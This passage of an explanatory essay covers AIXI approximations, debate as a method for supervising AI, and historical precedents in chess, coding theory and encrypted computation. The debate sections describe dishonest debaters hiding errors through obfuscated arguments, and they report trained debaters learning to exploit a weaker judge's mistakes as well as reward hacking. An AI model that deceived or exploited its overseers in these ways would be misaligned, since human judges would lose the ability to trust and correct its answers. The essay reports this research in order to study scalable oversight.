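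- They sample some possibilities at random, where the full method would go through them all. A large enough sample gives nearly the right average, but it can miss something rare and important.
- They replace search with learning, by training a system on many examples until it produces answers directly. This can be very fast, but a proof about the search doesn't cover the trained system.
- They change the guarantee, for instance from "the best choice" to "the best choice that any program of this size would make". They can then still prove something, though perhaps not what anyone wanted.

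Researchers have tried all four methods on AIXI. They have mostly used the fourth on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

### AIXI with a time limit

AIXI*tl* changes the guarantee. Hutter's first idea was to keep AIXI's formula but allow only environment programs of limited length and running time. In chess, this agent would do at least as well as any player that searches every line of play in the time allowed. Hutter considered this useless in practice because such a player plays very badly.

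He then set out to match every program that could control the agent, however it worked. AIXI*tl* runs all programs of up to $l$ bits for up to $t$ steps per cycle and follows the one with the best plan. To compare plans, it needs each program to estimate the reward its plan will bring, and a program could simply output an enormous number. Hutter's remedy was to demand a proof:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its own reward. The standard is the expected reward under Solomonoff's weights.
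2. Keep the programs that have such a proof, and discard any longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs for $t$ steps each. Count any that haven't finished as estimating zero.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest estimate.

In every cycle, the winning estimate is at least as high as that of any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes time of the order of $2^l \cdot t$, but before the first cycle the agent has to check all the proofs, which takes

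$$O(l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P})$$

steps. Hutter expected this to be much the larger cost, because a proof about a program is usually far longer than the program. If proofs may have 10,000 bits, the number of strings to check has 3,011 digits.

For fixed limits, both $2^l$ and the time for checking proofs are constants. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when comparing running times, and by that convention AIXI*tl* is as fast as the best program it competes with. This is correct, but the constants are so large that nobody could ever run AIXI*tl*.

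The new guarantee also leaves out some good programs. A program might act well but take far too long to justify a high estimate of its reward, like a chess player with excellent intuition who can't explain it. Another program might never overestimate its reward but have no short proof of this. And because AIXI*tl* can switch programs in any cycle, a program may have to continue a plan that another began, which Hutter compared to taking over someone else's chess game.

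### Context trees and sampled futures

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) restricted AIXI's hypotheses and sampled its plans. Their agent ran on a workstation.

The agent predicts each bit of its next observation and reward from the bits just before it. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies which recent bits matter. The smallest tree uses only the overall frequency of 0s and 1s. The next one keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, and larger trees use bits from further back. As in Solomonoff induction, a tree's starting weight halves with every extra bit in its description.

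Take the string 010101 again, and allow only the two smallest trees, with equal weights. The first symbol serves as context, so the trees have to predict 10101. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the rule for the next symbol is

$$P(1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

where the second tree uses only the counts that match the last symbol. Multiplying the probabilities of the five symbols gives 3/256 for the tree that ignores the past and 15/128 for the other. The second figure is ten times the first, so the second tree now has 10/11 of the weight. It gives a probability of 5/6 that the next symbol is 0, and the first tree gives 5/12. The weighted average is about 80 per cent.

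With longer contexts there are far too many trees to list, but a method called context tree weighting averages over all of them at once. It works on one large tree that contains all the others. At each node $n$ above the bottom level, it computes

$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{kt}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

Here $P_{kt}^{n}$ is the probability of the data seen at that node if the hypothesis stops there, and the other term covers every hypothesis that also depends on whether the next earlier bit is 0 or 1. If hypotheses can use up to six previous bits, there are about 210 billion trees, but each new bit changes only seven nodes. Veness and colleagues used up to 96 previous bits.

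This shortcut computes the average exactly, so the only loss in prediction comes from restricting the hypotheses. If the environment depends only on a fixed number of recent steps and its rules don't change, the agent's average squared error shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$ after $n$ cycles. But a tree can't represent a short program that prints the digits of π. The last few digits don't help predict the next one, so the agent would treat the sequence as noise, while Solomonoff induction would learn to predict it.

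AIXI plans by considering every possible future. In one test task, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, with 4 actions and 16 possible observations at each step. Over eight steps, there are about 280 trillion sequences of actions and observations, even without counting the rewards. For each move, the agent instead sampled 500 futures from its own model, with more samples for actions that had done well so far or that it had rarely tried. With enough samples, this method's estimates approach those of the exhaustive search.

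Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks without telling it the rules. The table shows what it needed to come close to the best possible score on five of them.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
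| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

In the tiger task, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold, and the agent can give up some reward to hear a clue that is right 85 per cent of the time. In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, the agent won about 0.06 chips a round against an opponent that played an equilibrium strategy, which is the most any player can win against that opponent, to two decimal places.

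The tasks tested learning more than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the planner with a much simpler one, the scores hardly changed on most tasks. The clearest exception was a harder version of the tiger task, where the agent had to sit down to listen and stand up to open a door. The average reward on that task fell from 3.97 to -0.97.

They also tried a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could sense only what was near it or in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

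Unlike AIXI, the agent needed a separate rule to make it explore. An agent that looks four or eight steps ahead often can't estimate the value of new information, so Veness and colleagues had theirs act at random much of the time at first and less often later. They also thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

### Neural networks as approximations to Solomonoff induction

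Neural networks, which replace search with learning, now routinely handle images and sound. Large language models use a type of neural network called a transformer. Their basic training task is to predict the next symbol of a sequence, which is the task Solomonoff studied, so some researchers have asked whether training leads them to approximate his predictor.

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) proposes several hypotheses about how transformers might approximate Solomonoff induction. It reports that existing findings partly fit them, but that limits on computation complicate the comparison. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) is more cautious. Solomonoff induction averages over programs, while a transformer learns a finite set of operations on lists of numbers, and the two are not mathematically equivalent in general. The theorem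 that Solomonoff's predictions converge on the true probabilities is about the ideal predictor, so it doesn't automatically apply to a transformer.

So the comparison helps explain why predicting text well might require general abilities, but an engineer can't use it to decide when to trust a particular model. With context trees, we can list the hypotheses, give their weights and state the conditions under which the predictions converge. If the agent fails, we can check whether those conditions held. Nobody can list a transformer's hypotheses, so when it makes a bad prediction we can't easily tell whether it couldn't represent the right pattern or just didn't learn it. For Soares's purposes this is a serious loss, even though transformers are far more capable than the agent that played Kuhn poker.

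### Debate with unlimited debaters

Debate addresses a different problem, which is how to train an AI system to give true answers to questions that people can't answer or check themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Each states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

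To see how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 8, and the judge can only add and test one number. The answer is 4, but Alice says 5. She then has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 5, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that range in turn. These are the claims she makes:

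| Range | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 to 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 to 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

Bob chooses 5 to 8, then 7 to 8, then 8, and the judge sees that 8 isn't prime. If Alice had put the extra prime somewhere else, Bob would have chosen the ranges containing it. If she had said 4 and told the truth at every split, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. So with perfect play, Alice wins exactly when her first answer is right. The game tree has eight numbers at the bottom, but the judge follows only one path through it. For a range of $2^{200}$ numbers, the judge would need only 200 additions and one primality test.

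More generally, let $H$ be the judge's program, $q$ the question and $x_0, x_1, \dots$ the statements. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1$$

This means that she has an opening statement for which, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge finds in her favour. A judge who answers alone can decide the problems in P. If Alice may offer one statement as evidence, the judge can decide the problems in NP, and each further turn moves up one level in a standard hierarchy of harder problems. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the length of the question, debate can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than such a power. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every problem in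 PSPACE can be written as a formula of this kind, and the formula's $H$ can be used as the judge.

This result limits the judge's computation but not the debaters'. Bob has to know which of Alice's figures is false, so he has to count the primes himself. For numbers of $n$ bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 200 bits. They called the result an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

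*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's share of the work further. It proves that for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only about $\log n$ places in the transcript, where $n$ is the length of the question. For a question of a million bits, that is 20 places, up to a constant factor. This saves human time, which is limited, but it doesn't help Bob find the false figure.

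### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what goes wrong when the debaters are limited too. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. They had no fix for one tactic, which they called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible parts that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

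They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal any factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and almost any small range the judge checks will contain no factor.

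The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's proof, so the judge sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains a mistake but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would succeed, because an argument about ranges looks so different from a proof that a test works. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could respond to every physics question they had studied with an obfuscated argument that was hard to distinguish from an honest one.

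They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the set of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to a class called MA, which contains the problems where a yes has a short proof that a fast program using random numbers can check with high reliability. MA is close to NP, which needs only one AI offering evidence and no opponent, so nearly all the extra power of debate had come from assuming unlimited computing power.

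The loss matters in practice because experts often know things they can't prove to an outsider step by step. A physicist may be rightly 90 per cent sure of an answer because of concepts learned over years. An argument that avoids those concepts may be so long that the physicist couldn't find a mistake in it either.

### Limiting the honest side's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, changed the guarantee to require that the honest debater can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning has $T$ steps, an honest debater needs about $T \log T$ steps of work, while the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large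 $T$ is. Obfuscation fails here because Bob has enough computation to check every step himself.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study as badly flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them agree.

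Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every estimate is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows as $K^2$ but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With the published protocol's constants, the judge would need roughly 20 million samples to settle one objection, even with $K = 1$. The computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

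The main drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument. An AI that writes software would have to explain why every part of its code works in enough detail for a person to check any step. A more powerful AI might reach a correct answer by a fast computation that can't be explained in human terms at a manageable length, and this kind of debate couldn't verify the answer. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements have to be right.

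### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts, but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into $q$ subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In each round, if Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains an amount that depends on the size of the error. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

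Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake among ten parts again, his next error is at most about 0.01. Alice can no longer gain much by obfuscating, because she can't find the mistake herself.

This rule creates a difficulty for an honest Alice. If her argument fails whenever any one of a hundred steps is false, a dishonest Bob can give each step a 1 per cent chance of being false and reject the whole argument, while being only slightly wrong about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers drawn from Bob's estimates, and $M(z)$ the conclusion that follows from $z$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever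 each answer in $z'$ has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

$$\Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

If 8 of 12 studies support a drug, overturning two of the 8 is enough to defeat the claim that most of the 12 do. If someone picks the two at random, each of the 8 has a one in four chance of being overturned, and the claim is certain to fail. This is the worst case, so $\rho$ is 4. For the argument that needs all of its hundred steps, $\rho$ is 100. Evidence from many independent sources is therefore fairly stable, while a long mathematical proof is not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof-checking program could handle the mathematical parts.

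If a debate can go $d$ levels deep, an honest Alice with a stable argument, who knows the answers to all her subclaims, can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ whatever Bob does. For any strategy of Alice's there is also a Bob, not much more complex than she is, who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin of error that shrinks as Bob gets larger. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable. So the method may reject true claims that have only unstable arguments, but on average a dishonest Alice can't profit from making one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.

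Training can require far fewer debates than it would with simple debate. With 12 subclaims at each of ten levels, a Bob who picks subclaims at random would need about 62 billion debates to catch a single hidden mistake. If $\rho$ is 4, about a million debates are enough for training to detect a difference, up to a constant factor. But Alice's guaranteed payoff is then about one part in 4 million, and $\eta$ has to be smaller than that. Bob's size grows in proportion to both $1/\eta^2$, which is more than 17 trillion here, and $2^{3q}$, which is about 69 billion for 12 subclaims.

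There is also no practical way to find this Bob. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which takes exponential computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. It is itself an unbounded solution, so anyone using the method has to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough Bob.

### Experiments with language models

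The theorems assume that the judge decides the last small question correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 507 people and several language models as judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns per side of at most 100 words each. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

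The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. The contrast is good evidence that people benefit from hearing an opponent. But random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6 per cent is still far from the reliable judge in the theorems. Groups did somewhat better, going from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when their votes were weighted. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent was not statistically significant.

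The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setup, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall was not quite significant. When similar AI judges discussed a debate among themselves, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. If false positions are sometimes more persuasive, lying may not always be harder than refuting a lie.

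*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that could be checked automatically. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this with a judge that heard only the proposer, and scored the judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions. Under the main instructions, the critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no real difference in the other two.

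In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, the theorems assume that a debater knows more than the judge and that the judge checks the disputed point, and debate helped only in the pairs that met both conditions.

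They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference and that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the theory, an answer and one objection reach only two levels above P, and any further power comes from additional turns. Real debates may need those turns only on harder questions, or current models may be unable to use them.

Both groups instructed existing models to debate but did not train them to do it. Irving and colleagues' argument is about what debaters learn when they are trained to win, so these experiments test it only indirectly. The experiments also didn't use the prover-estimator rules, so they provide no evidence on whether ordinary arguments are stable enough. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 experiments that did train debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that, compared with standard training on AI feedback, debate training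 reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI as judge and improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

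## Precedents where a solution in principle came into use

Several older problems were first solved in principle, with practical limits ignored, and later solved in a form that people use. In MIRI's 2015 post, Soares cited as precedents Claude Shannon's work on chess, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation, and Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms for probability. Error-correcting codes, computing on encrypted data and a lemma from combinatorics fit the pattern at least as well. People remember all these cases because they succeeded, so they can show how a solution in principle helps but not how often it does.

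### Chess

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel toured America with the Turk, a cabinet with a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Poe rightly concluded that someone was hiding inside. He also tried to prove that no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in a calculation follows from the one before, so an inventor like Charles Babbage can arrange gears to go through the steps. But in chess, he thought, no move has to follow from any other, and the opponent may do anything.

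Poe lacked the idea of searching through possible games. A chess position determines the legal moves and the legal replies to each, though not which move will come next. A machine that considers every reply doesn't need to know which one the opponent will choose. Babbage believed that his planned Analytical Engine could play chess, as van den Herik recounts in *Computer chess* (2018), though he described a program only for noughts and crosses.

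Poe had another argument, which started from the fact that the Turk sometimes lost. In the Southern Literary Messenger he reasoned that a real machine would always win, because the principle that let it win one game would, with some extension, let it win them all. Shannon later called this a non sequitur. But Poe was partly right, because a machine that searches to the end of every game uses the same principle as one that searches three moves ahead. His mistake was to ignore the difference in cost. (He also overlooked the possibility that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.)

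The theory of such searches developed slowly. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo defined a winning position mathematically and argued that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than there are positions. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that his paper did not use the method of working backwards from the end of the game, although textbooks often credit him with it. The earliest use they found was in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. In 1948 Turing and David Champernowne wrote instructions for a future chess machine, described in ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, later said that the basic method had seemed obvious to them long before Shannon's paper.

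*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains in one paragraph how a machine could play perfectly. The machine lists every possible continuation to the end of the game, then works backwards to find which moves force a win or a draw. With about 30 legal moves in each position and 40 moves by each side, there are about $10^{120}$ continuations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million a second would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about $10^{106}$ years.

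The rest of the paper is about playing well on a real computer. Shannon's program would stop after a few moves and score each position it reached. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and for the number of legal moves. The program then uses minimax, which assumes that White picks the move with the highest score and Black the reply with the lowest. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each:

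| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 7 | 2 |
| C | 6, 1, 4 | 1 |

White should play A, which guarantees 3 points. Minimax scores all nine positions to find this, but alpha-beta pruning needs only six. Scoring A first shows that White can get 3. The first reply to B leaves White with 2, so B is worse than A whatever the other replies lead to, and the program skips them. It stops scoring C after the second reply for the same reason. The order matters, because the program would have had to score all nine positions if it had started with C and then tried B.

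With $b$ legal moves in every position and a search $d$ half-moves deep, where $d$ is even, minimax scores $b^d$ positions. If alpha-beta always tries the best move first, it scores only

$$2b^{d/2}-1$$

For 30 legal moves and three moves by each side, this reduces 729 million positions to 53,999. At a million positions a second, the search takes about a twentieth of a second instead of 12 minutes. No program can always try the best move first, but simple rules such as trying captures early come fairly close.

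Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that alpha-beta pruning always returns the same value as the full search, whereas most ways of bounding a solution give something up. Its inventors were slow to write it up because they thought little of it. According to van den Herik, Arthur Samuel had developed the technique by the late 1940s, and John McCarthy thought of it at a conference in 1956 and considered it self-evident.

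Shannon didn't have alpha-beta, but he proposed two other shortcuts. The first was to follow checks and exchanges of pieces until the position was quiet, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of queens is meaningless. The second was to ignore moves that looked pointless. He cited an experiment in which a chess master chose a move after considering only 44 positions. Shannon called a program with both shortcuts type B. He called one that searched every line of play to a fixed depth type A, and thought it would be slow and weak.

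Type A programs did better than Shannon expected. In a match by telegraph in 1966 and 1967, a Soviet type A program beat a more selective one from Stanford by 3 to 1. Computers also kept getting faster. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* reports a 4,000-fold increase in Deep Blue's speed since 1985. By 1996 it could evaluate 100 million moves a second, but it still lost its first match against Kasparov. IBM then improved the hardware and let its team adjust the scoring between games, and Deep Blue won in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

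Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves, scored the positions where it stopped and chose by minimax. The main change since then has been in how programs score positions. Shannon considered a program that would adjust its own scoring from experience, but he knew of no practical way to do it. AlphaZero, which also searched a tree of moves, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. In 2017 it beat the leading program, Stockfish, by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws.

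Chess therefore supports Soares's claim that programmers need certain concepts before they can start. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* asks readers to imagine Poe trying to write a chess program without the idea of a search tree. One exception is a machine Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built before the First World War, which could win with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules instead of searching, but such rules were feasible only for a very simple ending. Chess also shows that the solution in principle may be only a small part of the work. Shannon's paper described it in one paragraph, and the next 47 years of work went into pruning, scoring and hardware.

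### Error-correcting codes

Suppose a noisy line changes 11 per cent of the 0s and 1s sent along it. The obvious remedy is to send each bit three times and have the receiver take a majority vote, which leaves about 3.4 per cent of the bits wrong. Sending five copies reduces this to 1.1 per cent, but at a fifth of the original speed. With repetition alone, making errors as rare as you like would mean slowing down almost to nothing.

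In 1948 Shannon proved that this is false. Every channel has a capacity $C$, and at any rate below $C$ there are codes that make errors as rare as you like. For a line that changes each symbol with probability $p$, the capacity in bits per symbol is

$$C = 1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 11 per cent, $C$ is one half, so you can send almost one bit of message for every two symbols, with hardly any errors, if you encode long enough blocks.

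Shannon's proof doesn't construct a good code. It works by averaging over random ones:

1. To send a message at a rate of $R$ bits per symbol in blocks of $n$ symbols, give each of the $2^{nR}$ possible messages a codeword of $n$ coin tosses.
2. The noise changes about $pn$ symbols. The receiver therefore has about $2^{nH(p)}$ strings that could plausibly have been sent.
3. The chance that a particular wrong codeword is one of those strings is about $2^{nH(p)}/2^n$, which equals $2^{-nC}$.
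4. The expected number of wrong codewords among them is therefore about $2^{-n(C-R)}$. If $R$ is below $C$, this shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer.
5. If the average over all codes has few errors, at least one code must do as well as the average.

This is a solution in principle, because a program could test every code of a given length and keep the best. The search isn't even necessary, since most random codes are nearly as good as the average. The difficulty is decoding. If a block of 1,000 symbols carries 400 bits, the receiver has to compare what it got with $2^{400}$ codewords, or about $10^{120}$, which is also Shannon's figure for chess. Engineers needed a code with enough structure to make decoding practical that was still random enough to perform well.

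Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, describe how long that took. They measure progress by how much signal energy each bit needs, relative to the noise, to keep errors to one bit in 100,000. This ratio is given in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is about a factor of two. Without a code, a bit needs 9.6 dB. Under Shannon's theory, the minimum is −1.59 dB, so a code can save at most about 11.2 dB.

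For the first few decades, most researchers used algebra to design codes whose codewords differed from each other in as many places as possible. The results were elegant, but in standard use three well-known early codes gave gains of only 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 dB. One reason was that the codes were short. Another was that the decoders first rounded every received signal to 0 or 1, which discards the information about which symbols are doubtful and loses 2 to 3 dB.

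Robert Gallager had found a better approach in his 1960 doctoral thesis, which he published over the next three years. A parity check is a rule that certain symbols must contain an even number of 1s. In Gallager's codes, each check covers only a few symbols, chosen more or less at random. The decoder starts with a probability for each symbol and uses the checks to improve it. If a check covers three symbols, and the first is probably 1 and the second probably 0, that is evidence that the third is 1. The decoder repeats this across all the checks until the probabilities settle. Computers of the 1960s were too slow to make much use of long codes of this kind, and most researchers ignored the codes until David MacKay, Radford Neal and others revived them in the mid-1990s.

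In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues in France announced turbo codes. A turbo code encodes the same data twice, the second time in a scrambled order, and two simple decoders pass their estimates back and forth. It came within about 0.7 dB of Shannon's limit, so close that some experts suspected a mistake. In 2001 another group designed a version of Gallager's codes with a theoretical limit 0.0045 dB from Shannon's. In simulations with blocks of ten million symbols, the code came within 0.04 dB of Shannon's limit.

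Neither family started with a proof that it could reach capacity on noisy lines like these. *Channel polarization* (Arıkan 2008, published in a journal in 2009) supplied codes with both such a proof and a fast decoder. On a channel that erases half of the symbols at random, a sender can transmit two bits by sending their sum (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then the second bit. The receiver decodes the first bit first, which requires both symbols, so it fails with probability 3/4. Once it knows the first bit, it can recover the second from either symbol, so it fails only if both are erased, with probability 1/4. In effect, two uses of the same channel have become one channel that is worse than the original and one that is better.

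Repeating this with pairs of these channels gives four channels that fail with probabilities of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. After many rounds, nearly every channel is almost perfect or almost useless, and the share of almost perfect ones approaches the capacity, which is one half here. The sender puts data on the good channels and fixed symbols on the bad ones. Encoding and decoding a block of $N$ symbols each take about $N\log N$ steps.

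This proof applies to very long blocks. On the erasure channel, halving the gap to capacity requires a polar code about twelve times as long, but a random code only four times as long. At ordinary lengths, the first polar codes performed worse than turbo codes or Gallager's codes until researchers improved the decoder. 5G phones now use polar codes for control signals and Gallager's codes for data.

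Turbo codes came 45 years after Shannon's theorem, and practical codes proven to reach its limit took about 60. Throughout that time, engineers could use the theorem to tell how much room for improvement was left. Costello and Forney point out that the methods that succeeded also came more directly from Shannon's use of randomness than algebraic coding did. This is better evidence for Soares's argument than chess is, because without the theorem engineers would have had little reason to think that codes this good existed.

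### Computing on encrypted data

In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether someone could compute on encrypted data without being able to read it. This would let a hospital send encrypted records to an outside company, which could analyse them and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital could open. Methods that could either add or multiply encrypted numbers soon followed, but until 2009 nobody knew how to do both without limit, which is necessary to run any program on encrypted data.

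A solution in principle here has to let honest users run it in polynomial time, however large the constants, while keeping it infeasible to break. It can't assume unlimited computing power, because the company could then break the encryption. Craig Gentry found the first such solution in 2009.

A scheme that Gentry and three colleagues published a year later is simple enough to work by hand. The secret key is an odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit $m$, choose a random number $q$ and a small random number $r$, and compute

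$$c = pq+2r+m$$

Decrypting $c$ means dividing it by $p$ and taking the remainder, $2r+m$. The bit is 0 if the remainder is even and 1 if it is odd. The remainder measures the noise, the small random disturbance that hides the bit.

Let $p$ be 101, which is far too small to be secure. Then 712 is an encryption of 1, because it is 7 × 101 + 5, and so is 411, which is 4 × 101 + 7. Their sum is 1,123, which leaves a remainder of 12. That is even, so it decrypts to 0, the last binary digit of 1 + 1. Their product is 292,632, which leaves a remainder of 35. That is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the value of 1 × 1. Both the sum and the product can be computed without the key. But the noise in the product has grown to 35, from 5 and 7. Multiplying the product by another encryption of 1, such as 914, whose remainder is 5, would bring the noise to 175. Because 175 is more than 101, the remainder would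 be 74, which decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

A larger key allows more multiplications but always runs out eventually. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, starts from the fact that decryption is itself a computation:

1. The owner of the data encrypts the secret key and gives the encrypted key to the company.
2. When a result has become too noisy, the company runs the decryption program on it, using the encrypted key.
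3. Decryption removes the old noise. Because the key was encrypted, the bit that comes out is encrypted too.
4. The new result has only the noise that the decryption program added, however noisy the old one was.

This works if the scheme can run its own decryption program and still have room for at least one more operation. Gentry's first version couldn't, so he had to move part of the decryption work into an extra hint that the owner publishes. He also had to assume that giving out an encrypted copy of the key is safe.

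In 2011 Gentry and Shai Halevi published the first working implementation. Refreshing a single bit took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the security level. In 2012 Gentry, Halevi and Nigel Smart ran AES, a standard encryption method, on encrypted data. Processing 54 blocks of 16 bytes took about 36 hours. By 2015 an improved program could process 120 blocks in about four minutes. Also in 2015, Léo Ducas and Daniele Micciancio cut the time for a single logical operation, including the refresh, to about half a second. A year later another group cut it to less than a tenth of a second. In 2025 the company Zama reported a refresh in under a millisecond on a graphics processor. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated a specialized chip that processed an encrypted query in 14 microseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor.

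These programs do somewhat different things at different levels of security, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But going from 30 minutes to a millisecond in 14 years is a speedup of nearly two million times, far more than hardware alone could have provided. Most of the improvement came from new schemes. Within a few years, researchers replaced the mathematics of Gentry's original scheme but kept his account of noise and his idea of bootstrapping.

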